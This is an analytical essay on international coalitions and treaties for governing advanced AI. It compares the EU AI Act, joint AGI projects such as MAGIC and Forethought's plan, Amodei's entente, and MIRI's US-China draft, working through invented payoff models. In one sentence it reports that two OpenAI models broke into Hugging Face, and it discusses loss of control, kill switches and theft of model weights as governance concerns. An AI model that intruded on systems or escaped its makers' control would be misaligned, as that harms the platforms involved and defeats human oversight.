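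The unit that evaluates the models is small, with 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also depends heavily on what companies disclose. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

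The Act applies to foreign developers as well as European ones, so it makes access to a large market depend on safety rules. But it regulates developers and their models, whereas the IAIO would assess countries. An American company can sell a compliant model in Europe whatever American law requires, and a foreign government gains no special access for its companies by regulating them better. The Act also doesn't ban imports of goods that were designed with AI abroad, such as a pump with an AI-designed motor. It doesn't require other governments to impose the same restrictions, so a developer that finds the rules too strict can sell elsewhere instead.

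The European approach may be better for some purposes. The Commission can examine the model people will use, and Europe can keep a dangerous model out without condemning a whole country. But the approach doesn't stop a developer from being reckless with a model it never offers to Europeans, including one it uses only inside the company.

European rules can still spread without a club. Trager and colleagues note that the EU's privacy regulation has influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. That regulation also lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws the EU judges adequate, and the AI Act has no similar provision. If the EU offered similar treatment to countries with adequate AI laws, governments would have a reason to meet its standard, and the AI Act would work much more like a club.

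## Would a joint international AGI project work as a club?

Governments could also build the most advanced AI together and share it only with countries that agree not to build their own. In return for keeping the rules, countries would get use of the project's models, part of its income or a vote on what it does. Most such proposals are for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.

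A share in a joint project is easier to take back than a chip, because a country that leaves can lose its votes, income and access to the models on the same day. But the project has to produce something valuable before its members can share it, and the most valuable AI may be too dangerous to share.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946. An international Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. An early version of the plan would have spread the plants across several countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its soil would not gain a monopoly. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to losing its veto over punishments.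 The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Authority as a possible inspiration for an organisation that controls powerful AI. The Authority is also a warning, because the plan required the leading country to give up an advantage it already had and its main rival to accept controls while still behind. An AGI project that included the United States and China would require much the same of them.

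### MAGIC

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in which one international facility would have sole permission to train AI above a set amount of compute. They argue for a monopoly because a model might become dangerous during training, so inspecting it only once it was finished would be too late.

Members would impose a moratorium on large training runs outside the joint project by ordering cloud companies to refuse them, and would check one another's enforcement. They would also keep a directory of advanced chips. Countries that stayed out, or joined and broke the rules, could not buy chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment from members. The compute limit would fall as algorithms improved. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue.

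Researchers at MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and only then move slowly to stronger ones. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody yet knows how to prove this for a general-purpose model, so if MAGIC followed its own rule, it might stay at GPT-4's level for years.

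The facility would stand in a neutral place, cut off from the internet. Each scientist would know only part of the work, accept monitoring of their private life and face prison for leaking secrets.

Member states would support MAGIC collectively under a treaty, although the paper does not say how much each would pay. The United States and China might lead, but every country could join. The first benefits would be scientific results like those from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Giving such results to one more member costs almost nothing, so MAGIC has no reason to limit its size as a swimming club does. If MAGIC later built general-purpose systems that it judged safe, members would share the economic gains.

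Hausenloy and colleagues accept that openness conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would therefore have no access to the laboratory, and would give up frontier development now in exchange for a promise of benefits later.

The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to this and what laws they would need. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries with most of the advanced developers first ban large training runs at home, then negotiate a treaty, and then create MAGIC. The countries with the most to lose would therefore act first, before the reward exists.

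### From MAGIC to A Narrow Path

Later that month, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which shares an author with the MAGIC paper, added some of the missing details and recommended the consortium to governments preparing for the Bletchley Park summit. It set the limit at $10^{24}$ operations, the figure that Trager and colleagues gave as an example of when a developer should need a licence. Models above a second, lower threshold would need regulation. The paper also proposed a "kill switch" and regular drills, in which regulators would time how long it took to halt a training run or withdraw a model. A draft treaty with two thresholds, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), followed in November.

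Models trained with far more compute than the plan's threshold of $10^{24}$ operations are now in everyday use. Governments that adopted the plan today would have to decide whether to exempt these models, withdraw them or hand them to the project.

In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, with Miotti as lead author. Its first phase would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The joint project, now called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), comes only in the second phase, alongside an agency that would check compliance as nuclear inspectors do. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained that GUARD would give countries that might otherwise go ahead alone an outlet for their ambitions, and would share its results with them once researchers had proven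 those results safe. GUARD was mainly a reward for accepting the ban, unlike MAGIC, which had been the institution that carried it out.

ControlAI has since put much of its effort into national law. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes its draft bills for Britain and the United States and proposes a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the original idea. It would stop dangerous advances everywhere instead of moving them into a shared laboratory.

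Other proposals keep the idea of a joint laboratory. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only inside one. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a later paper by researchers at the Canadian institute behind the convention, examines how to design such a laboratory, though none exists.

### Sharing without a monopoly

A joint project can run alongside others. The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe would be a partnership between governments and companies. It could buy access to existing models or pay for new ones that the market neglects, such as models that work well in less common languages. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries.

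The Collaborative would begin as development aid, but Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that it could become a club by offering membership and safe technology to countries that regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use. They see two difficulties. The most powerful systems are useful for almost anything, including weapons, so sharing them could spread the danger. Many poorer countries also lack the infrastructure and trained people to make much use of them, which makes the offer less valuable to the countries it is meant to attract.

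Several quite different plans are called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Miotti and Wasil used the term to mean a secret monopoly. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies, possibly at several sites. Ho and colleagues use CERN as the model for an AI Safety Project that would do only safety research.

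CERN publishes its results, which makes them a public good. An AI laboratory that did the same would give outsiders nearly everything it gave its members. Ho and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing that the project publish its safety findings and license other valuable inventions cheaply to members. This division seems sensible, because keeping safety knowledge from outsiders would be dangerous.

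### Fifty-two percent for the United States

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives much more detail about ownership and control. Forethought offers the plan as a tentative best guess and expects many specifics to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 in which governments jointly owned communications satellites.

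The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others matter to chip production. Taiwan and China could both join later, but Taiwan would not be a founder because that might keep China away.

The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and eventually superintelligence. Members would stop training frontier models elsewhere without the project's permission. The draft treaty sets the threshold at $10^{27}$ operations, a thousand times Miotti and Wasil's limit.

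| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15% in total | Yes |
| Later members, including companies | 23% | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Apparently not |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Forethought accepts American dominance because it thinks the United States would otherwise probably build AGI without partners.

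The requirement for the founders' consent matters because the United States might otherwise be able to win a two-thirds vote alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, their shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 points, or 78%. That would be enough unless the rules counted the non-voting shares in the total. The United States would still need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty that accompanies the plan mentions only the two-thirds vote. This is presumably an oversight, and a negotiator from a smaller country would want to correct it.

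Voting rights offer little protection if a government seizes the data centres by force. Forethought's plan therefore puts half of the computing power outside the United States and gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of every model's encrypted parameters, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full set.

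These safeguards would make a seizure harder, but I doubt they would make it impossible. Splitting a model's parameters protects a stored copy better than one in use, because a computer needs usable parameters to run the model. A government that had seized a data centre could also try to disconnect the switch. The safeguards might let other members stop the United States from acting alone, but those members still could not pass a major decision without it.

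### Should countries that stay out benefit too?

MAGIC would reserve its benefits for signatories. Forethought wants countries outside the project to benefit too, so that they have less reason to steal its models or race against it. A country is "in good standing" only if it verifiably stops training frontier models without permission and refrains from attacking members.

| | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
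|---|---|---|
| **Joins** | Scientific results, and later a share of economic gains | Profits in proportion to investment, influence over decisions, the right to buy advanced chips, and everything in the row below |
| **Stays out, but stops frontier training** | No promised benefits, and no advanced chips from members | Cheap but limited access to models, trade in AI products, a small share of ownership, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty |
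| **Stays out and keeps training** | No promised benefits, and no advanced chips from members | None of these benefits, and no AI-related trade |

This generosity leaves most of the incentive to join intact, because members also receive the benefits given to outsiders in good standing. Suppose those benefits are worth 10 units, membership adds another 4, and a member has to invest the equivalent of 3. A member ends up with 11 units and an outsider in good standing with 10. If the project doubles the benefits of good standing, the totals become 21 and 20. Joining is still worth 1 unit more, but a country now loses twice as much by returning to frontier training.

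In the notation used earlier, $b$ now rewards good standing instead of membership. The safety condition applies to everyone who receives $b$, so Forethought's club effectively includes non-members in good standing. They may free-ride on the project's costs, which members pay, but not on the restraint it requires. Giving a tenth of the ownership to others does reduce members' profits. Fixed shares should at least limit the endless bargaining that made Nordhaus wary of payments between countries.

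The two designs are also similar in that an ordinary signatory of MAGIC gives up frontier training and receives benefits from a laboratory it does not run, much like a Forethought non-member in good standing. That difference in membership matters most for a country such as China, which might refuse to join an organisation with an American majority but still want something in return for restraint.

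Good standing could also discourage theft, because a member caught stealing would lose it. If good standing is worth 10 units and members have an even chance of identifying the thief, the expected loss from an attempt is 5 units. That won't deter a government that expects a stolen model to give it a decisive military advantage. A country that refused to join MAGIC would also have no benefits to forfeit.

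Outsiders also have to believe the promise. Deciding whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision, so the United States could block the project from recognising a rival that had met every condition. The countries that left the Financial Action Task Force's grey list at least had a published route off it. And if members promise non-aggression only to countries in good standing, other countries may reasonably see that as a threat.

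Both designs share a more basic weakness, because members must make sacrifices long before they see the benefits. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding agreement on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless it also offers access to AI. But the project may be unable to release its most valuable results. The interviewer on the Future of Life Institute Podcast asked Miotti whether a country such as Nigeria would receive the benefits, given that the same discoveries could be used for harm. Miotti replied that the project could release research that was safe by design and send some of the rest only to participating governments. The reward for joining may therefore shrink as AI becomes more powerful.

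Some benefits are also hard to withhold. Once doctors know how to cure a disease, the knowledge will spread, and few governments would want to defend keeping a cancer treatment from non-members. Access to a model over the internet is much easier to cut off. The difficulty of withholding some benefits may be why the projects still rely on chips. MAGIC would deny chips to non-signatories, and Forethought would let only members buy the best ones. In Belfield's proposed US-led allied project, access to chips is a key reason to take part.

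### Too much power in one place

Whoever controlled the world's only AGI would have enormous economic and military power. The futurist David Wood argues in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025) that the few people who control such systems deserve as much attention as the systems themselves. His concern applies even to decent people, who might put their own security first if they feared that rivals would attack or displace them.

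Forethought replies that an international project is safer in this respect than a purely American one, because the partners would insist on checks. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a democratic coalition is unlikely to want that. This argument is somewhat weaker when the United States has 52% of the votes, because the American president then holds the median vote on every ordinary question.

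Forethought concedes that the project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Companies can check one another, but they also race. People who mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI therefore have more reason to accept a monopoly than people who mainly fear how its owners would use AI.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* tries to guard against both dangers. It proposes concentrating most frontier computing in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, while letting member states keep their own means of stopping dangerous work. These would range from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state. Such powers would restrain a tyrannical organisation, but a government could also threaten to intervene because it disliked a decision.

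### Would the project be any safer?

Moving AGI development into a government project doesn't solve the technical problems that companies face. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the American government alone, and warns that it could do more harm than the present system if it were not cautious enough. Among the proposed safeguards are:

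- a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse new training runs;
- thresholds of risk at which development must halt;
- checkpoints where the project must show evidence of safety before continuing;
- a formal way for staff to dispute a decision, with a representative to keep them anonymous.

An international project would need similar rules. Forethought's proposed project is weakest on the first, because its list of major decisions does not include starting a larger training run. The project's general safety policy would need two thirds of the votes, but unless that policy said otherwise, the United States could authorise a new run alone.

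The plan would also speed up AI development. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to put the project far ahead of any competitor. Forethought would accept reaching AGI sooner in return for more control over the final stages, when being able to pause for even a few months might be extremely valuable. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the project does pause, and its owners would have a financial reason not to, because they earn nothing from a model they decide not to deploy.

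The best reply is that a project without rivals would lose only time by delaying a model, whereas a company that delays one for six months may lose its customers to a competitor. But this is true only while the ban on other projects holds, which depends on countries that have not joined.

dw2 weighed the choice between a monopoly and a pause in November 2024. The case for a monopoly is that no pause can last forever, so a carefully chosen group should build superintelligence before a reckless one does. Wood still preferred to begin with a pause, because even a careful group might lose control of what it built. If the science of predicting AI's abilities went well, governments could then allow a single project.

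A monopoly might also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress than one. As a fallback, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but these would be harder to secure and control. A joint project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Ho and colleagues would reduce this risk by letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a company.

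### A target for thieves

A laboratory holding the world's most advanced AI would be a target for every capable intelligence service. Hausenloy and colleagues take encouragement from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in strict secrecy even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The project kept its secret from most of the public, but Soviet spies at Los Alamos obtained detailed information about the bomb's design.

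It is fairer to compare the project's security with that of the companies that hold the best models now. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing a model's parameters. Governments could give the project that help, and guarding one developer should be easier than guarding several. But a thief who broke into the project might take everything at once, and each additional member brings more people who could leak.

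Spreading the work across countries reduces the damage from a single break-in or military strike, but gives attackers more targets. Forethought's proposal to split the model's parameters among the founders would also help, since a thief who stole one founder's part could not run the model. But encryption cannot stop departing researchers from taking home the ideas they remember.

### One more competitor

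If governments set up a joint project without restricting other developers, they may just add another entrant to the race. The existing companies would keep going and might speed up to stay ahead.

This concern applies to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, which argues that mid-sized economies with strong AI resources could build competitive frontier models together. They would probably have enough computing power within a few years, but would need much more investment to keep up afterwards.

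Newer figures suggest that would be hard. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and a large gap is likely to remain through 2030. Data centres in different countries can now work on the same training run, so Europeans could combine their computing power. But this would not increase the total number of chips, and nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods for such shared training at the scale of the largest models.

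Supporters can reply that the project need not win the AGI race to be useful. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with capable AI might make the race less dangerous, because falling behind one of the leaders would matter less. The coalition could also use its models for defence, such as repairing weaknesses in critical computer systems.

Forethought thinks such a project could also be useful in bargaining. Countries that could build their own AI would have more influence over the terms of an American-led project, especially if they formed a coalition before negotiating. But some of the threats that would give them this influence are alarming, such as threatening to race faster with fewer precautions or to sell a model's parameters to China. The United States might refuse to give in, and the coalition would then have to either back down or make AI less safe.

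## Would the countries that matter most gain by joining?

The earlier condition for joining a club, $b + d > c$, treats the cost of membership as a single number. For AI, that cost has two quite different parts. One is the ordinary expense of keeping the safety standard, such as testing models, paying inspectors and releasing products later. The other is giving up the freedom to race for the most powerful AI, which matters little to most countries and enormously to a few. A state therefore gains by joining if

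$$b + d > m + r$$

Here $m$ is the cost of compliance and $r$ is the strategic value of staying free to race. As before, $b$ is the value of the withheld benefit and $d$ is how much joining lowers the state's own risk.

### One offer, three states

Suppose a club offers advanced chips to any state that keeps its standard. The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| State | $b$ | $d$ | $m$ | $r$ | Gain from joining |
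|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip importer with no frontier developer | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 | +9 |
| Second-placed developer | 10 | 8 | 6 | 25 | −13 |
| Leader, which supplies the chips | −3 | 10 | 8 | 30 | −31 |

The importer gains by joining, since it gets the chips and gives up only a race it had no chance of winning. But its $d$ is only 1, because a country with no frontier developer has little dangerous work to stop. A club could recruit a hundred such states and appear successful while barely reducing the risk.

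The second-placed developer also wants the chips, but a little less because it makes some of its own. It stays out because it still hopes to win, or at least fears what the leader would do after winning. As its chip factories improve, $b$ will shrink, weakening the club's offer.

The leader is the hardest to attract, because nobody can reward it with its own chips. Its $b$ is negative, since membership requires it to turn away customers. It needs another reason to join, most obviously that its rival would stop too.

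Suppose the two developers negotiate a treaty that takes effect only if both ratify it. Each government's decision then determines what the other does, so $d$ includes the danger from the rival's projects as well as from its own. $r$ also shrinks, because neither side has to race just to avoid being overtaken.

| State, if the treaty binds both or neither | $b$ | $d$ | $m$ | $r$ | Gain from joining |
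|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-placed developer | 10 | 22 | 6 | 12 | +14 |
| Leader | −3 | 24 | 8 | 12 | +1 |

Both countries now gain by joining, but the leader gains only slightly. If its government thinks the risks are half as large, its $d$ falls to 12 and it loses 11 units by joining. If it doubts that inspectors would catch the rival cheating, its $r$ rises back towards 30. Evidence about the danger and reliable inspections therefore matter far more to the leader than any of the club's rewards.

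### How the payoffs differ from climate

Because of the weakest-link problem, a single country that stays out of an AI club can do far more harm than one that stays out of a climate club. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A club's effect therefore depends heavily on how capable its most advanced non-member is, and much less on how many members it has.

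Relative position also matters more for AI than for climate. Countries in Nordhaus's climate model care about their own income and climate damage, not about whether they emit more than their neighbours. With military power, one country's gain is its rival's loss. Even a halt that applies equally to everyone can look unfair, because it keeps the challenger in second place and stops a leader that expected to pull further ahead from doing so. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their own plan.

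The largest difference is the prize a country might win by racing. Suppose an embargo would cost a country 10% of its annual output for three years, or 30% of one year's output, and its government believes that racing has a one-in-five chance of bringing power worth five years' output. The expected prize is one year's output, more than three times the cost of the embargo. Nordhaus's tariffs would cost the country far less than this embargo, so they would not change the decision. The winner might also be able to force other countries to lift the embargo.

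These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that trade penalties work best while powerful AI still seems distant. The penalties may stop working when governments think it is close, which is when a club would need them most.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the AI escapes its makers' control. If racing also carries a one-in-five chance of a disaster that would cost the country five years' output, the expected prize falls to zero and even a mild penalty is enough to make joining worthwhile. A government's willingness to join therefore depends on whether it thinks the winner of the race would control the AI it built. The main proposals for founding a club differ on this more than on anything else.

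### When national and international rules fail

Some AI problems don't need a club. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies ways of governing AI by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules apply to AI's development, spread or use. Professional norms may be enough where developers would all benefit from following the same rule and only have to agree on which one. The usual model is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. They had earlier suspended some of that research, but only as a temporary measure, and the precautions allowed it to resume.

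Norms break down when each country gains by ignoring a rule that the others keep. Emery-Xu and colleagues think national standards can work well for the way companies use AI, but are less viable when countries are racing to develop it. A government that slows its companies gives foreign competitors an advantage. States then need explicit rewards and penalties to cooperate, which is the argument for a club.

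Emery-Xu and colleagues find that only one multilateral approach to governing powerful military technologies has a strong precedent. It combines limits on who may acquire the technology with norms about how its owners use it, as the nuclear regime does. This approach requires relatively little of the countries already ahead. Restricting what the major powers may develop would address more of the risk, but the paper finds no clear case of major powers accepting such restrictions on a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

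Inspection is also harder for great powers to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency's most intrusive work has mainly involved regional powers. And inspecting a cyber weapon may make it useless, because the target can then repair the flaw it exploits, whereas counting the bombs in a depot doesn't make them less destructive.

A state that doesn't know whether it will win the race has reason to support limits that protect the losers. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to want weaker governance, or rules that mainly keep others out, as it becomes more confident of winning. In the notation above, a confident leader's $r$ goes up and its $d$ may go down. So a club is easier to found while the outcome is uncertain, and a club designed by the likely winner may restrict everybody else.

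It helps that companies currently do most frontier development, because governments can fine companies or order them to stop, which they cannot easily do to one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that this may not last, because governments may try to catch up if they notice how far they have fallen behind the companies.

### Starting with the democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would win the AI race by securing its supply of chips, building more powerful AI quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Its rivals would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to accept the same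 offer and "give up competing with democracies".

The entente attracts the leader by requiring very little of it. The United States would keep its freedom to race and gain allies and suppliers. Importers would get access to AI. China's $r$ would fall, because a race it could not win would be worth less to it.

The condition for joining, however, is political support. Amodei's central passage on the strategy, quoted at length in Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), includes no safety standard. Members could meet all the terms and still build AI that none of them could control.

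Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bases his reply on that possibility. He argues that an American race for AGI practically guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects both to lose because he judges that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling it.

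If Tegmark is right, $r$ is negative, because a government gains nothing by building uncontrollable AI first and is safer stopping even if its rival carries on. He therefore expects the United States and China to adopt national safety standards out of self-interest. Controllable tools that met the standards could go ahead, but AGI would have to wait until its developers could guarantee its safety quantitatively, much as makers of jet engines must now show a very low failure rate. Once both countries had such standards, they could harmonise them and jointly press everyone else to follow, so his alternative to the entente would end with a sort of club led by the two rivals.

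The appeal to self-interest is the weak point, because national standards of this kind would need leaders in Washington and Beijing to share Tegmark's view that nobody can yet control AGI. A leader who saw a fair chance of controlling it would be back in the kind of race where Emery-Xu and colleagues expect national standards to fail. One reader who responded to Tegmark's essay pointed out that people also disagree about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears a dictatorship more may accept a good deal of technical risk to stay ahead of one.

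Others reject the entente's politics. The magazine Current Affairs considers its division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

The plan has also weakened since 2024 because the United States has not consistently withheld the chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported in January that President Trump was easing the ban on advanced chip exports and moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In May, Anthropic still argued that democracies must lead and that their main task was to avoid squandering a substantial compute advantage.

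In June 2026, Amodei proposed rules that could serve as the missing standard. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory independent testing of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposal was mainly about American law. If the allies adopted the same rules and made them a condition of access, the entente would look much more like a safety club. But the United States would then have to accept limits on itself, so it would again be difficult to get the leader to join.

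### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 starts with the United States and China, the two countries whose restraint matters most. They would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later admit other powers.

The draft would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, though existing models could stay in use. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre. Members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. They would also ban some research, because better algorithms had been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds a year.

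For the two founders, the reward is each other's restraint, as in the second table. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow because of the founders' influence, and the draft gives them further reasons:

- Members may buy AI chips from one another, with approval as the default. For sales to non-members, the default is refusal.
- Members may buy chipmaking equipment only if the whole Council agrees.
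- Non-members may still rent monitored chips in members' data centres over the internet, though the drafters suggest that members could end this too.

If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, the draft allows members to restrict trade with it, which could include refusing its AI services. They may also restrict its assets, deny visas to its citizens and appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft does not generally ban imports from non-members.

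If these measures fail, or in an emergency, members may use force. They could sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. An attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, limit harm to civilians where practical, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a non-member could become a target even if it had never announced such an aim.

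Scher and colleagues count being able to make and own chips without a "protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. A country outside the agreement would have to consider the danger of attack as well as the loss of chips, and some governments would probably call that coercion. The drafters reply that states already act against threats to their survival, and that written rules make such action more predictable and harder to abuse. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would attack a rival's superintelligence project even without a treaty.

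The withdrawal terms are much stricter than those in most treaties. A country must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must send its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment to places abroad that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face force if it starts building superintelligence. These terms would stop a state from leaving with its chips only if the other members could make it comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres.

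The founders would be hard to discipline. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site and a finding that a member has broken the rules both need the Council's unanimous approval, so either founder could block a case against itself. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the threat to withdraw or use force. Two nuclear powers could hardly use force against each other safely, so the agreement probably holds only as long as both governments think it protects them.

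Such an agreement also becomes harder to design as AI improves. Scher and colleagues drafted theirs when it was not clear that existing models could do much of the research needed to build superintelligence. If models can do that research, inspectors must monitor what people use them for as well as how developers train them. By September 2026, a leading developer had said that models were already helping to automate the development of their successors, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

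Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests reaching an agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips. They would then tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps, while testing inspection methods together.

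Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the standard objection on 8 September 2026, shortly before planned talks with China. "We can't pause", he said, because "the Chinese won't pause". That is a good argument against stopping alone, but not against a treaty that binds both countries or neither. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, said the remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American position or that the position would stay the same whatever China did.

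China's state broadcaster had set out conditions for the talks a little earlier. It wanted the talks to distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and any rules to apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing has a selfish reason to negotiate, because an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Chinese leaders may also expect such a system to come from an American company in a hurry. The think tank proposed fairly small first steps, including an emergency line for AI incidents, a narrow shared definition of a security threat, and a promise by both sides to publish their research on controlling AI.

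### Starting with the middle powers

A coalition could also begin without either superpower. A 2025 proposal by researchers who want to prevent superintelligence focuses on the middle powers, countries with substantial economies but little chance of leading the race. Their position is poor whoever wins. If the winner loses control of its AI, they suffer along with everyone else, and if it keeps control, they may remain independent only because the winner allows it. For such a country, $r$ is small and $d$ could be large if its joining helps to stop someone else.

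Members would accept inspections similar to those in MIRI's draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would set red lines for dangerous research, each with a penalty fixed in advance. As a country crossed more of them, members would jointly move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Acting together is meant to make the penalties predictable and to spread any retaliation across the coalition.

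None of this would start until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Governments could sign early and see who else was willing without yet provoking a superpower. The population test is harder to pass. The European Union produces roughly a sixth of world output but has less than 6% of the world's people, so a coalition without China would probably need India or a long list of other populous countries.

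#### The tipping argument

According to the proposal, each new member would close another market to countries outside the club, so they would lose more by staying out. This would persuade the next country to join. Eventually, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining first, because the one left outside would be isolated from the rest of the world.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country outside the coalition loses $10x$ units from the penalties, where $x$ is the coalition's share of the world economy, and would lose 4 units by joining. It joins once $10x > 4$, when the coalition has more than 40% of the world economy. Countries that would lose less by joining do so earlier, which can raise the coalition's share enough for others to follow.

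Now suppose the countries still outside punish anyone who joins, and that this costs a new member $6(1 - x)$ units. The condition becomes

$$10x > 4 + 6(1 - x)$$

Retaliation raises the tipping point from 40% to 62.5%. When the coalition starts operating at 20%, a typical new member would avoid 2 units of penalties but pay 4 in compliance and 4.8 in retaliation. Even a country with a compliance cost of only 1 unit would wait until the coalition reached about 44%. Hagen and Schneider found a similar threshold for climate tariffs, where retaliation broke up coalitions that began too small.

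The example overstates what a country with no frontier developer would lose by staying out. The loss would be less than $10x$, because the coalition's heaviest penalties are for countries that pursue dangerous research. Trade alone would give the first members too little reason to join, so they would need to join out of fear of superintelligence.

The last step of the tipping argument is doubtful for a different reason. If one superpower joined, the other would have no rival in the race, and its $r$ might go up. Isolation would have to slow the holdout's AI development enough to outweigh that advantage. A coalition that controlled the chip supply might slow a country that depended on imports that much, but not one that could make enough good chips at home.

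#### Pressure on the first members

A superpower could deal with coalition members one at a time instead of retaliating against them all. A critic of the proposal pointed out that the United States could make it attractive for each member to leave. Many depend on American military protection, cloud computing and AI models. A promise to share the losses from retaliation may not reassure a government that has just lost its security guarantee.

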